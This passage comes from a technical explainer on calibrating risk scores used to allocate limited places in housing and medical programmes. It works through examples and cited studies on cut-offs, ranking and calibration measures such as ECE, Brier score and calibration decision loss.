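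Doubling the scores doesn't change the order, since the ratios become 0.30 and 0.20. But squaring them gives 0.0225 for the cheaper tenant and 0.09 / 3 = 0.03 for the other, which reverses the order. The programme would then spend its 3 units on the expensive tenant and reach a third less than it could have. Squaring would not affect a list based on risk alone, because it keeps the risks in the same order.

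Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the allocation, whatever the costs are. Any other distortion changes the ratio between at least two people's scores, and for some pair of costs that change puts the wrong person first.

Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2026) prove a more general form of the ranking rule in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, using the expected benefit of treatment instead of risk. The rule follows from a 1957 result that the way to pack the most value into a knapsack with a weight limit is to start with the items worth most per unit of weight. Their example is an intensive care unit with two types of patient. Admission raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for one type, who stay 20 days, and by 5 points for the other, who stay 5 days. With 100 beds, admitting only the first type saves 0.5 lives a day, while admitting only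 the second saves 1.

Costs are often uncertain too, and are easy to average wrongly. Kalashnov and colleagues show that the programme should divide expected benefit by expected cost, instead of averaging each person's ratio. Suppose that people with a particular record cost either 1 or 9, with equal probability. Their expected cost is 5, but the average of 1/1 and 1/9 is about 0.56, which corresponds to a cost of only 1.8 per person. Ranking by that average would make this group look nearly three times as good value as it is.

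### Split budgets and predicted totals

An authority divides 200 places between two hospitals in proportion to their predicted cases. Patients at both hospitals have the same mix of risks as the tenants in the tenant example, so each hospital should expect 115 cases and get 100 places. But one hospital's scores are 50% too high, so its predicted total is 172.5 cases. It gets 120 places and the other gets 80.

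Both hospitals rank their own patients correctly, but the one with 120 places gives 20 of them to people with a 20% risk, while the other turns away 20 people with a 40% risk. The loss is 20 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 4 cases. The authority could have avoided it by ranking all 2,000 patients on a single list, even with the same faulty scores. The first hospital's 20% group has an inflated score of 30%, which is still below the 40% score of the second hospital's top group, so all 200 places would have gone to the patients at highest risk.

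Errors that affect a whole site are common in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer, and that university hospitals may see more patients with a condition than regional ones do. The direction of the error is not always easy to guess. They describe a model of coronary artery disease built with data from 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. Its predictions were too high and too extreme in Innsbruck, even though 44% of patients there had the disease.

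Sometimes a county sets its budget according to the predicted total. If it funds one place for each predicted loss, correct scores produce 115 places for the 1,000 tenants and doubled scores produce 230. The larger programme reaches 66 expected losses and the smaller one 43, so the tenants benefit from the mistake. But all the extra places go to class B, where each loss reached costs twice as much as in class A. The county might have preferred to spend the money on something else, but it can't see the higher cost from the doubled scores, which make class B look as risky as class A really is.

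The number of people eligible for statins depends heavily on the combination of risk score and cut-off. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, cite an earlier estimate that using the new score, PREVENT, with the old cut-off would make about 14.3 million fewer American adults eligible. A health system that planned around the new score alone would therefore have prepared for a fall in demand. But the guideline of March 2026, which adopted PREVENT, also lowered the cut-off and added other grounds for treatment, including kidney disease and long-term risk. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues estimate that the full guideline raises eligibility from 31 million adults to 42.2 million.

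### The loss at a cut-off

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give an exact formula for what miscalibration costs when a cut-off settles each case separately. Let t be the cut-off that an official applies to the score, and t\* the true risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. Among people with score p, the average loss is

The loss from an error in the score p is U × |c(p) − t\*| if the score and the observed rate c(p) lead to different decisions, and 0 if they lead to the same one.

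The decisions differ when p is at or above t but c(p) is below t\*, or when p is below t but c(p) is at or above t\*. U is the loss from acting on somebody who would not have had the outcome, plus the loss from failing to act on somebody who would. For a housing programme that deducts λ for every place, U is 1 and t\* is λ.

When the price and the cut-off are both 0.30, the doubled scores cause a loss only in class B. Class B scores 0.40 but has an observed rate of 0.20, so the official gives places to 200 people who should not get one at that price, and loses 0.10 on each, or 20 in total. The gap between score and rate is twice as large in class A, which scores 0.80 and has a rate of 0.40, but it causes no loss because both are above 0.30. There is no loss in class C either, because its score and rate are both below 0.30.

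Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, reach the same formula for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. They stress that a mistake occurs only if the predicted and true risks are on opposite sides of the threshold, so a larger gap between them does not necessarily lead to more mistakes. They also criticise methods that count wrong decisions without considering how much each one harms the patient. A patient whose true risk is just past the threshold loses almost nothing from the wrong treatment.

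Among the Vanderbilt patients, the effect of a score change on eligibility depended heavily on how far scores were from the cut-off. The switch to PREVENT lowered the average score by 10.7 percentage points for patients aged 70 to 75 and by only 0.9 for patients in their forties. Yet with the 7.5% cut-off, eligibility fell by 97.8% in the younger group. Wright and colleagues explain that the older patients had averaged 18.8% on the old score, so many stayed above the cut-off even after a large drop. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* (2023) similarly traces differences in care between groups to the spread of their scores and to calibration around the thresholds.

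The formula for a cut-off agrees with the formula for displaced places. In the example with faulty scores in the South, a programme with a cut-off of 0.30 serves class A in the North but wrongly refuses the 50 members of class A in the South. It loses 0.10 on each, or 5 altogether. If it must fill 100 places, it gives the remaining 50 to class B in the North and loses another 0.10 on each. The total loss is then 10, the same as before.

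Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that an official can leave the scores alone and just move the cut-off if the calibration curve never falls as the score rises. The new cut-off is the score at which the observed rate reaches t\*. For the doubled scores this is 0.60, which separates class A from class B and removes the whole loss. No cut-off can do this in the case with faulty scores in the South, where people with a score of 0.16 have a higher observed rate than people with 0.20. Any cut-off low enough to include class A in the South also includes class B in the North. Recalibration, which replaces each score with an estimate of its observed rate, fixes both cases.

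Moving the cut-off does not reduce the data needed, because the official has to estimate the calibration curve either way. But the official can also use the curve to tell whether a correction is worth making. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this with six language models that detect hate speech, on 14 datasets and with 11 different values of t\*. They used the calibration curve to estimate the loss from the formula, then recalibrated the models and measured the actual improvement. The estimate explained most of the variation in the improvement (r² = 0.88). ECE and three other general measures of calibration error predicted it very poorly. Detecting hate speech is very different from allocating housing, but the result is what we would expect from the formula, since those measures do not depend on where the cut-off is.

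More data do not always reduce the loss. The earlier model scores class B at 30% instead of 20%, with a cut-off of 25%. If its form is too simple for more data to correct this error, it would make the wrong decision every time with unlimited data. With a small sample, its estimate varies and sometimes falls below 25% by chance, which leads to the right decision. Dominitz and Manski found this effect in their calculations and argue for choosing the model and the cut-off together, because the ideal cut-off for a correct model may be a poor one for a wrong model.

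### Choosing a cut-off with only a bound on the error

An official may know roughly how large the errors in the scores could be but not their direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022) address this case in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*. They consider every situation in which the error is at most α and choose the cut-off with the smallest worst-case extra loss compared with the best cut-off in hindsight.

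In the main illustration, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 5%, which means that the benefit of treating someone who needs it is 19 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If a patient has a calibrated score of 4%, the doctor would not treat. But if the score could be off by 8 percentage points, the true rate might be as high as 12%, and withholding treatment could lead to a loss of 7 points. The loss from treating is at most 5 points, because the true rate can't be lower than zero, so the doctor should treat.

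The same comparison gives the general rule. For a score p below α, refusing treatment can lose p + α − t\* and treating can lose t\*. Treatment is the safer choice when p is above 2t\* − α. When the score may be out by at most α at any value, the cut-off is therefore:

- 0, if t\* is below α/2;
- 2t\* − α, if t\* is between α/2 and α;
- t\* itself, if t\* is between α and 1 − α.

When the threshold is near 1, the rule works in reverse and raises it. In the middle range, the possible losses on either side are equal, so the threshold stays the same. The adjustment therefore matters mainly for very low or very high thresholds, which do exist in practice. Dominitz and Manski mention an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. If that is the right threshold for a calibrated score, and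 the scores could be wrong by 2 percentage points, the rule would lower it to 1.32%.

The adjustment is larger if α limits only the average error, because the average can be small even when the error in a small group is very large. With a threshold of 5% and a limit of 6 percentage points on the error at any score, the cut-off falls to 4%. If the same limit applies only to the average error, the cut-off falls to the lowest step on the scale, and almost everyone gets treatment.

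Rothblum and Yona tested their rule on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. The results depended heavily on choosing a sensible α. The cautious cut-off improved decisions when the model was trained on little data, but with more data a large α made them worse. Setting α to the largest error at any score also often did harm, because that error occurred at high scores, which few patients had, and the rule then applied the same caution to low scores that didn't need it. The clearest success was with patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, which the model wasn't told. At some thresholds, doctors would have made better decisions for these patients by ignoring the model, and the cautious cut-off with α = 0.2 effectively removed that harm.

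The doubled tenant scores show the weakness of an error bound that doesn't include the error's direction. The largest error is 0.40, in class A. With a price of 0.30, the rule lowers the cut-off to 0.20, although the best cut-off for these scores is 0.60. The lower cut-off still admits classes A and B and excludes class C, so it neither adds to the 20 lost nor recovers any of them. A rough estimate of the calibration curve would be far more useful to the official than a precise bound on the error.

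Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, instead consider an official who knows that scores match the observed rate on average among the people the official would accept, and also among those the official would refuse, but not whether each individual score does. They prove that trusting the scores is then the best policy for the worst case. Someone who could see the calibration curve might still do better if errors within one of those groups cancelled out.

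A programme with 100 places can't guard against score errors by lowering its cut-off, because that lengthens the queue without adding places. But a bound on the error can help it decide which cases to recheck. If no score is off by more than α, two tenants whose scores differ by more than 2α are in the right order. Suppose α is 5 percentage points and the last place goes to a tenant who scores 40%. A tenant who scores 25% can't have a higher true risk than that person, but one who scores 35% could.

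## How calibration error is measured

To estimate a calibration curve or bound a score's errors, officials need both scores and outcomes for people who did not get the programme's help, because the score predicts what happens without it. A programme that serves everyone at the top of its list therefore has no such records for the highest scorers, the group for which it most needs them. Los Angeles's lottery avoids this problem because the county can compare scores with outcomes among the people who were not selected.

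### Observed and expected totals

The simplest check divides the number of people who had the outcome by the sum of everyone's scores. This observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is 1 when the two totals are equal and above 1 when the scores are too low on average. If 115 of the 1,000 tenants lose their homes, the ratio is 115/230 = 0.5 for the doubled scores and 115/80.5 = 1.43 for the scores that are too low in the South.

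Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, try out 32 measures on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the estimated probabilities for all 894 added up to only about 353, so the ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.23.

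Errors that cancel out don't show up in the ratio. Suppose a model scores class A at 0.64, class B at 0.20 and class C at 0.011. Added up over all cases, these scores total about 112, so the ratio is 1.03. Yet class A's score is 24 percentage points too high, and class C's is less than a quarter of the true rate.

### Calibration intercept and slope

The next two measures use odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the logarithms of the odds:

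log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score.

For a calibrated score, a is 0 and b is 1. The calibration intercept is the estimate of a when b is fixed at 1 (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*). A negative intercept means that the scores are too high on average. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the odds implied by its scores needed multiplying by about 2.2. The intercept measures much the same thing as the O:E ratio, which is easier to interpret.

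To get the calibration slope, the analyst estimates a and b together and reports b. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high-risk people scored too high and low-risk people scored too low. The model with scores of 0.64, 0.20 and 0.011 has a slope of 0.5. Its scores imply that class A's odds are 7.1 times class B's, but the true ratio is 2.7, the square root of 7.1.

Overfitting is a common cause of a low slope. A model that is too complex for its data learns chance patterns, and its predictions for new people are then too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues reported in 2019 that the coronary model that predicted poorly in Innsbruck had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04. ADNEX's scores were too low, but their spread was about right, with a slope of 0.93.

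If a score's only faults are a wrong intercept and a positive slope other than 1, its ranking is still correct.

But scores can have a perfect intercept and slope and still be far off for some groups. Suppose another city has 100 tenants with a score of 0.40, 200 with 0.20 and 700 with 0.05, and the observed rates are about 52%, 10% and 6%. The middle group has only half the risk that its score implies. The O:E ratio is still 1, the intercept 0 and the slope 1, because the overestimate in the middle group offsets the underestimates in the other two.

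### Calibration plots

A calibration plot would show that error. It has the score on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, and it estimates the calibration curve c(p). One way to draw it is to sort people by score, divide them into five or ten equal-sized groups, and plot each group's observed rate against its mean score. Another is to fit a smooth curve with a method such as loess, which estimates the rate at each score mainly from people with similar scores. ADNEX's curve is almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level.

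The appearance of a calibration plot depends on how the analyst groups or smooths the data. In Los Angeles, the high-risk list contains about a tenth of the people eligible for prediction, so a plot with ten equal groups would show the whole list as one dot. That dot could lie on the diagonal even if the scores within the list were in the wrong order.

A plot can also be perfect when people with the same score have different risks. If 100 tenants in the North and 100 in the South all score 0.20, and their true rates are 30% and 10%, the dot is still on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues call a score with a perfect plot "moderately" calibrated. "Strong" calibration would require the score to match the true rate for every combination of characteristics that the model uses, which they consider unachievable in practice. Analysts can at least draw separate plots for important groups, which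 is a first step towards multicalibration.

Some studies report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which groups people by score and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the score is calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the p-value shows neither the direction nor the size of the errors. The test can easily fail to detect serious miscalibration in a small study, and can give a significant result for a trivial error in a very large one.

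### Expected calibration error

In symbols, the expected calibration error is

ECE = E|E[y | p] − p|.

The inner expectation is the observed rate at a given score. Analysts usually estimate ECE by sorting people into bins by score. They take the gap between the mean score and the observed rate in each bin, multiply it by the bin's share of people, and add up the results. Here is an example with 200 people:

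| Score | People | Expected outcomes | Actual outcomes | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 12 | 9 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 12 | 16 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 30% | 0.10 |

With one bin for each score, the estimate is

(80 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.065.

If we merge the two lower scores into one bin and the two higher scores into another, the lower bin has 21 outcomes against 20 expected, and the upper bin has 22 against 20. The estimate falls to 3/200 = 0.015, less than a quarter of the previous figure. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that analysts can use the choice of bins to fudge their results, deliberately or not, which they see as a particular problem when regulators want a universal standard.

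The true calibration error may not be 0.065, because chance moves the number of outcomes in each bin up or down, and taking absolute values counts both kinds of deviation as error. Even if these scores were perfectly calibrated, the four-bin estimate would average about 0.043 in samples of this size.

Binned estimates overstate calibration error more when there are more bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a perfectly calibrated score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate from n people in K equal bins averages about K/(6n). For 1,000 people, that is equivalent to an error of about 4 percentage points at every score with 10 bins, and about 13 points with 100 bins.

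Binning biases estimates of calibration error in two opposite ways. Wide bins hide real errors that cancel out within them, as *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) explains, while narrow bins make noise look like error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the estimate can be too high or too low, and that adding bins does not always improve it.

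*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 estimators on predictions from real models, using simulated outcomes so that the true error is known. Most of the estimators that used the same data to fit the calibration curve and measure the gap overestimated ECE in 69–98% of trials. The V-ECE method instead fits the curve on part of the data, then checks whether the remaining outcomes differ from the scores in the direction that the curve predicts. On average, this cannot overestimate the true error, and versions of the method did so in 13–34% of individual trials. The median true ECE was 0.012, far less than the 0.043 that chance alone would produce in the four-bin example.

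No method can reliably estimate ECE without some assumption about the calibration curve. Suppose everyone has a slightly different score close to 0.5, and half of them have the outcome. The true rate might be 50% at every score, making the ECE almost zero, or it might jump between 0% and 100% from one score to the next, making the ECE almost 0.5. The records would look the same in both cases because there is only one outcome at each score. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that even some continuous curves make the error impossible to estimate from a finite sample.

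Real curves are rarely that jagged, so people with neighbouring scores can be used in place of people with the same score. Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, estimates the squared version of ECE without bins. It sorts people by score, multiplies each person's error, y − p, by the next person's, and averages the products. If the score is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel out on average. If the score is too high or too low over some range, neighbours' errors tend to have the same sign and the average is positive.

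### When a tiny change makes a large difference

Another fault of ECE, which would remain even with unlimited data, is that a tiny change in scores can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two people, one of whom will have the outcome. If both score exactly 1/2, the observed rate at that score is 1/2 and the ECE is 0. Suppose the score of the person who will have the outcome rises to 1/2 + ε and the other person's falls to 1/2 − ε, where ε is a tiny number such as 0.001. The two people now have different scores, and the observed rates at those scores are 1 and 0. Each score differs from its observed rate by 1/2 − ε, so the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499.

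When scores are grouped into bins, the estimated calibration error can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. This happens if, for example, one person has a score of 0.499 and does not have the outcome, while another has a score of 0.501 and does. An odd number of equal-width bins, up to 499, puts both people in the middle bin. Their average score and outcome rate are both 0.5, so the estimate is 0. An even number of bins has a boundary at 1/2 that separates them, and the estimate is 0.499.

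A small change in scores can make them more useful for allocation while making the expected calibration error (ECE) worse. Suppose a programme has one place and two candidates. If both score 1/2, the programme has to choose at random. If the right person scores 1/2 + ε and the other scores 1/2 − ε, it always chooses correctly.

### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error avoids the jump by changing how it weights the errors. Both it and ECE are the largest value of

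E[w(p)(y − p)]

over a set of functions w, which give each score a weight between −1 and 1. These are called distinguishing functions because a value other than zero distinguishes the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the scores as probabilities.

ECE allows any such function. The best choice is a weight of 1 where the score is too low and −1 where it is too high, so that every gap counts as positive. In the two-person example, the weight goes from −1 to 1 between two scores only 0.002 apart.

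Smooth calibration error allows only functions whose weights change no faster than the score:

|w(p) − w(q)| ≤ |p − q|.

The weights of the two people can then differ by at most 2ε, and the error is ε(1/2 − ε), or about 0.0005.

Gopalan and Hu prove that this restriction makes the measure stable. If the scores change by an average of d, the smooth calibration error changes by at most 2d. The change in y − p contributes at most d, because no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. The change in the weights contributes at most another d, because the weights can't change faster than the scores.

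In the example with 200 people, the best permitted weights are 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.9, which give an error of 0.0175 instead of 0.065. The four gaps alternate in direction, so they mostly cancel out. This cancellation makes the measure less sensitive to noise, but it could also hide a real error in a narrow range of scores around a cut-off.

Even with a stable measure, officials cannot tell whether an error changes who gets a place. The doubled scores are all too high, and in the example with the South's error, no score is too high. In each example, the best weights are therefore the same for everyone, and the smooth calibration error equals the ECE. The harmless error from doubling still looks worse than the South's harmful error. The next section covers calibration decision loss, which starts from decisions.

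### Cumulative differences

Another way to avoid bins is to plot a running total of the errors. Sort n people from lowest score to highest, and let

C(k) = (1/n) × the sum of (y − p) over the first k people.

*Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) compares such plots with ordinary calibration plots. Where the cumulative plot is flat, the scores are right on average. Where it rises, they are too low, and where it falls, they are too high. The steepness of the line shows the size of the error.

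Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues summarise the graph with two metrics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric is the line's greatest distance from zero. The Kuiper metric is the distance between the line's highest and lowest points, which equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of scores.

In the example with 200 people, the running total of actual minus expected outcomes is 4, 1, 5 and 3 after each successive score. The Kuiper metric is 5 outcomes, or 0.025 as a share of 200. Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated score a Kuiper metric of about 6 outcomes, so a value of 5 is no evidence of miscalibration.

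The result is clearer for the scores that are too low in the South, where the expected line rises by 34.5 outcomes. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, put the average range for a calibrated score at no more than about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the total number of outcomes, which is about 13 here. The steepest rise is at a score of 0.16, where the 50 tenants in class A who wrongly missed out on places account for 12 of the excess losses.

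Cumulative plots suit programmes that work down a ranked list, because the rise or fall over any part of the line shows how many more or fewer outcomes occurred there than the scores predicted. An official can check the top 100 people, the next 50 or any other group without choosing bins in advance. Errors that alternate quickly between underprediction and overprediction can still cancel out in the totals. Guy and colleagues consider ECE "irreparably problematic", and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues want cumulative methods to become standard. The 2020 paper, however, says the cumulative plots seemed only mildly more informative in its first three examples.

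### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, E[(p − y)²], and lower is better. With π as the base rate, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c(p))²] − E[(c(p) − π)²] + π(1 − π).

The first term, calibration, is zero for a calibrated score. The resolution term, which is subtracted, measures how far the observed rates at different scores differ from the base rate. The last term is the uncertainty in the outcome itself, which depends only on the base rate and can't be reduced by any score.

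For the tenants, the uncertainty is 0.115 × 0.885 = 0.1018. The table below compares the scores discussed so far.

| Scores | O:E | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Losses reached with 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of each class | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0893 | 40 |
| 11.5% for everyone | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1018 | 11.5 |
| Doubled | 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.0258 | 0.0125 | 0.1150 | 40 |
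| Too low in the South | 1.43 | 0.035 | 0.0046 | 0.0125 | 0.0939 | 30 |
| Too extreme (0.64, 0.20, 0.011) | 1.03 | 0.051 | 0.0068 | 0.0125 | 0.0961 | 40 |
| Perfect foresight, scores of 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.181 | 0.0825 | 0.1018 | 0.0825 | 100 |

The imaginary model with perfect foresight has the best Brier score despite having the largest calibration term, because its high resolution more than makes up for its poor calibration. A good Brier score therefore does not prove that a risk score is calibrated. The doubled scores have a worse Brier score than giving everyone 11.5%, even though allocating by them gives all 100 places to the right class.

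The Brier score also looks good when the outcome is rare. If 1% of people have the outcome, a model that gives everyone a score of zero has a Brier score of 0.01, even though it cannot rank anyone by risk.

Researchers still use the Brier score to measure calibration. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, a 2026 study, used it this way alongside calibration plots. But Van Calster and colleagues class it as a measure of overall performance, because it combines calibration with how well a model separates people who have the outcome from those who do not.

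### How many people a check needs

Suppose that 100 people have a score of 0.40, and 40 of them have the outcome. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.049, so the 95% confidence interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or about 30% to 50%.

The match looks perfect, but the true rate could easily be 33% or 47%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 370 people, and narrowing it to plus or minus 3 would take about 1,000.

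Ranking may need less precision than forecasting. If 40 of 200 people with a score of 0.20 have the outcome, the interval for their rate is about 14% to 26%. The interval for the people who scored 0.40 is entirely above that range, so the programme can be fairly confident about whom to serve first, even though its forecast of the losses among them could be 10 too high or too low.

Even the simplest check, the O:E ratio, needs many people when outcomes are rare. If the 1,000 tenants had perfectly calibrated scores, the ratio would still fall anywhere between about 0.84 and 1.16 in 95% of samples. With a base rate of 1%, the range would be about 0.4 to 1.6.

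A calibration curve needs even more data. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without. Meeting that minimum would take about 1,740 tenants at the 11.5% base rate, or 20,000 people at a base rate of 1%. For small datasets, they considered it defensible to check only the intercept and slope.

Even a large dataset may include few people near the top of the score range, where programmes allocate most of their places. If only 20 people score 0.80, anywhere from 13 to 19 outcomes would be consistent with good calibration. Combining several years of records reduces this uncertainty if the rates have not changed. Four years of records would cut the margin of error for class A from 10 percentage points to 5.

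Even if a score is perfectly calibrated, some points on its calibration plot are likely to miss the diagonal by chance. With ten groups and a 95% interval for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval does not include the diagonal.

### Current guidance

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (December 2025), the final version of guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, recommends publishing the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores of people with and without the outcome. The 2024 version specifies a smoothed calibration plot and recommends confidence intervals. It also says that the O:E ratio and slope can be enough when researchers test a model on the population for which they developed it, but that calibration matters more when they apply the model to a new place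 or period. Neither ECE nor the Brier score is on the list of essential measures.

*TRIAGE*, 2026 reporting guidance for clinical prediction models, asks researchers to name every measure they use and explain why they chose it. But it gives the Brier score, alongside the calibration slope, as an example of a calibration metric. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* found that only a quarter of the studies it covered had evaluated calibration at all.

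This guidance is for medicine, where doctors usually decide about one patient at a time. A programme with a fixed number of places should also publish the predicted and actual outcomes of people just above and just below its cut-off, separately for each district or other major group. In the tenants' case, those figures would show the error in the South.

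## Measuring miscalibration by the decisions it spoils

Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, measures a score's errors by how much they harm the decisions of people who act on it. It builds on the theorem that nobody can do better than to trust a calibrated score. The loss is how much better somebody could do than by trusting a miscalibrated one.

### Calibration decision loss

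Take one decision task with payoff u(a, y), and let σ(v) again be the best action for someone who believes that the risk is v. An official who trusts the score p takes action σ(p). An official who knew the calibration curve would take σ(c(p)) instead. The loss for this task is the difference between their average payoffs:

loss for one task = E[u(σ(c(p)), y)] − E[u(σ(p), y)].

A housing programme that deducts 0.30 for every place loses 20 outcomes among 1,000 tenants, or 0.02 per tenant, if it takes the doubled scores at face value. It loses 5, or 0.005 per tenant, if it does the same with the scores that are too low in the South.

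The calibration decision loss is the largest loss from trusting the score, over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. The limit on payoffs only sets the unit. If the best and worst results of a decision differ by $10,000, a calibration decision loss of 0.02 means that trusting the score costs at most $200 per person on average. This worst-case measure is useful to a developer who doesn't know how others will use the score.

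Gopalan and Hu prove that the measure always lies between two functions of the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and observed rate:

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

The lower bound comes from the quadratic payoff used earlier, where trusting the score loses E[(p − c(p))²]. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average.

The upper bound starts from the loss for a wrong yes-or-no decision at score p, which is U × |c(p) − t\*|, where t\* is the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. With payoffs between 0 and 1, neither kind of mistake can lose more than 1, so U is at most 2. The decision is wrong only if t\* lies between the score and the observed rate, so |c(p) − t\*| is at most |c(p) − p|. The average loss therefore can't exceed 2 × ECE. Gopalan and Hu extend this to tasks with more than two actions, using a result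 that the loss in any such task is at most the loss in the worst yes-or-no task with U = 2.

### Equal errors, unequal harm

Two examples from the survey come close to the two bounds. In the first, everyone has a score of 1/2 and the true rate is 1/2 + ε. The task is to guess the outcome, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who trusts the score is indifferent between the two guesses and may guess "no" every time, which is right with probability 1/2 − ε. Guessing "yes" would be right with probability 1/2 + ε, so the loss is 2ε, twice the ECE.

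In the second example, scores are spread evenly between ε and 1, and every score is too high by ε. The ECE is again ε. But whatever the cut-off t\*, the only people on the wrong side of it are those with scores between t\* and t\* + ε, who make up ε/(1 − ε) of the population. Their true risks are ε/2 below the cut-off on average, so with U = 2 the loss is at most

2 × ε/2 × ε/(1 − ε) = ε²/(1 − ε).

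If ε is 0.05, both scores have an ECE of 0.05, but the worst loss is 0.10 in the first example and about 0.0026 in the second. The first score puts everybody on the wrong side of one cut-off. The second has errors of the same size spread over the whole range, so any single cut-off has at most a few people on the wrong side.

The tenants' scores fall between these extremes. For the doubled scores, the calibration decision loss works out at 0.08. The worst task has three actions:

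| Action | Payoff if the tenant would keep the home | Payoff if the tenant would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 | 0 |
| Small grant | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Full place | 0 | 1 |

The grant is the best choice for risks between 40% and 80%. An official who trusts the doubled scores and breaks ties in favor of the more generous action gives grants to class B, which should get no help, and full places to class A, which would do better with a grant.

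For the scores that are too low in the South, the calibration decision loss is only about 0.019. The doubled scores still look about four times as bad, even though they waste no places and the South's low scores do. Calibration decision loss covers decisions that officials can make one person at a time, for which the doubled scores are in fact worse, but it doesn't cover a queue for 100 places.

Calibration decision loss also doesn't help anyone choose between two models, because it compares each model's scores only with a corrected version of those scores. A score of 11.5% for every tenant has a calibration decision loss of zero. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two models directly, by the largest payoff advantage one has over the other across all decision tasks with payoffs on a common scale. In one example, it rains on half of all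 days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance is calibrated. Another correctly forecasts 0% or 100% on 99% of days, but on the rest gives 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, yet is at least as good for every decision and better for many.

### Bounding the harm and estimating it

Like ECE, calibration decision loss can be impossible to estimate from a sample if everyone has a slightly different score. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An official who faced the quadratic payoff and already knew the outcomes could announce 1 at each score whose owner had the outcome and 0 at all the others, gaining at least 1/9 per person. The loss measured on the sample is therefore at least 1/9 when the true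 loss is zero, and adding more records would not correct the error.

They call a measure actionable if it limits the loss from acting on a score, and testable if a modest sample is enough to estimate it. The example leads to an impossibility result. No measure can both limit the loss of everyone who acts on the exact score and shrink towards zero on growing samples from a calibrated score.

One solution is to allow fewer corrections. Gopalan and colleagues compare trusting the score only with applying corrections from a chosen family. A finite sample is enough to estimate the loss if the family contains only corrections that never reverse the order of two scores, or only corrections that cross any given level at most a fixed number of times. It is not enough if the family contains all corrections that change no faster than the score, even though the same restriction on weights makes smooth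 calibration error easy to estimate. Such a correction can still cross a cut-off many times, and each crossing reverses a decision.

Rossellini and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2025 using cutoff calibration error, the largest total gap between outcomes and scores over any unbroken range of scores. The Kuiper metric estimates this quantity. The gain from any order-preserving correction to the scores is at most twice the cutoff calibration error.

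The tenant example shows that the restricted loss can miss errors that only reordering the scores would fix. When the South's scores are too low and the price is 0.30 per place, moving the cut-off does not help, so the restricted loss is zero. The full loss is 5 outcomes, because the right correction has to move a score of 0.16 above a score of 0.20.

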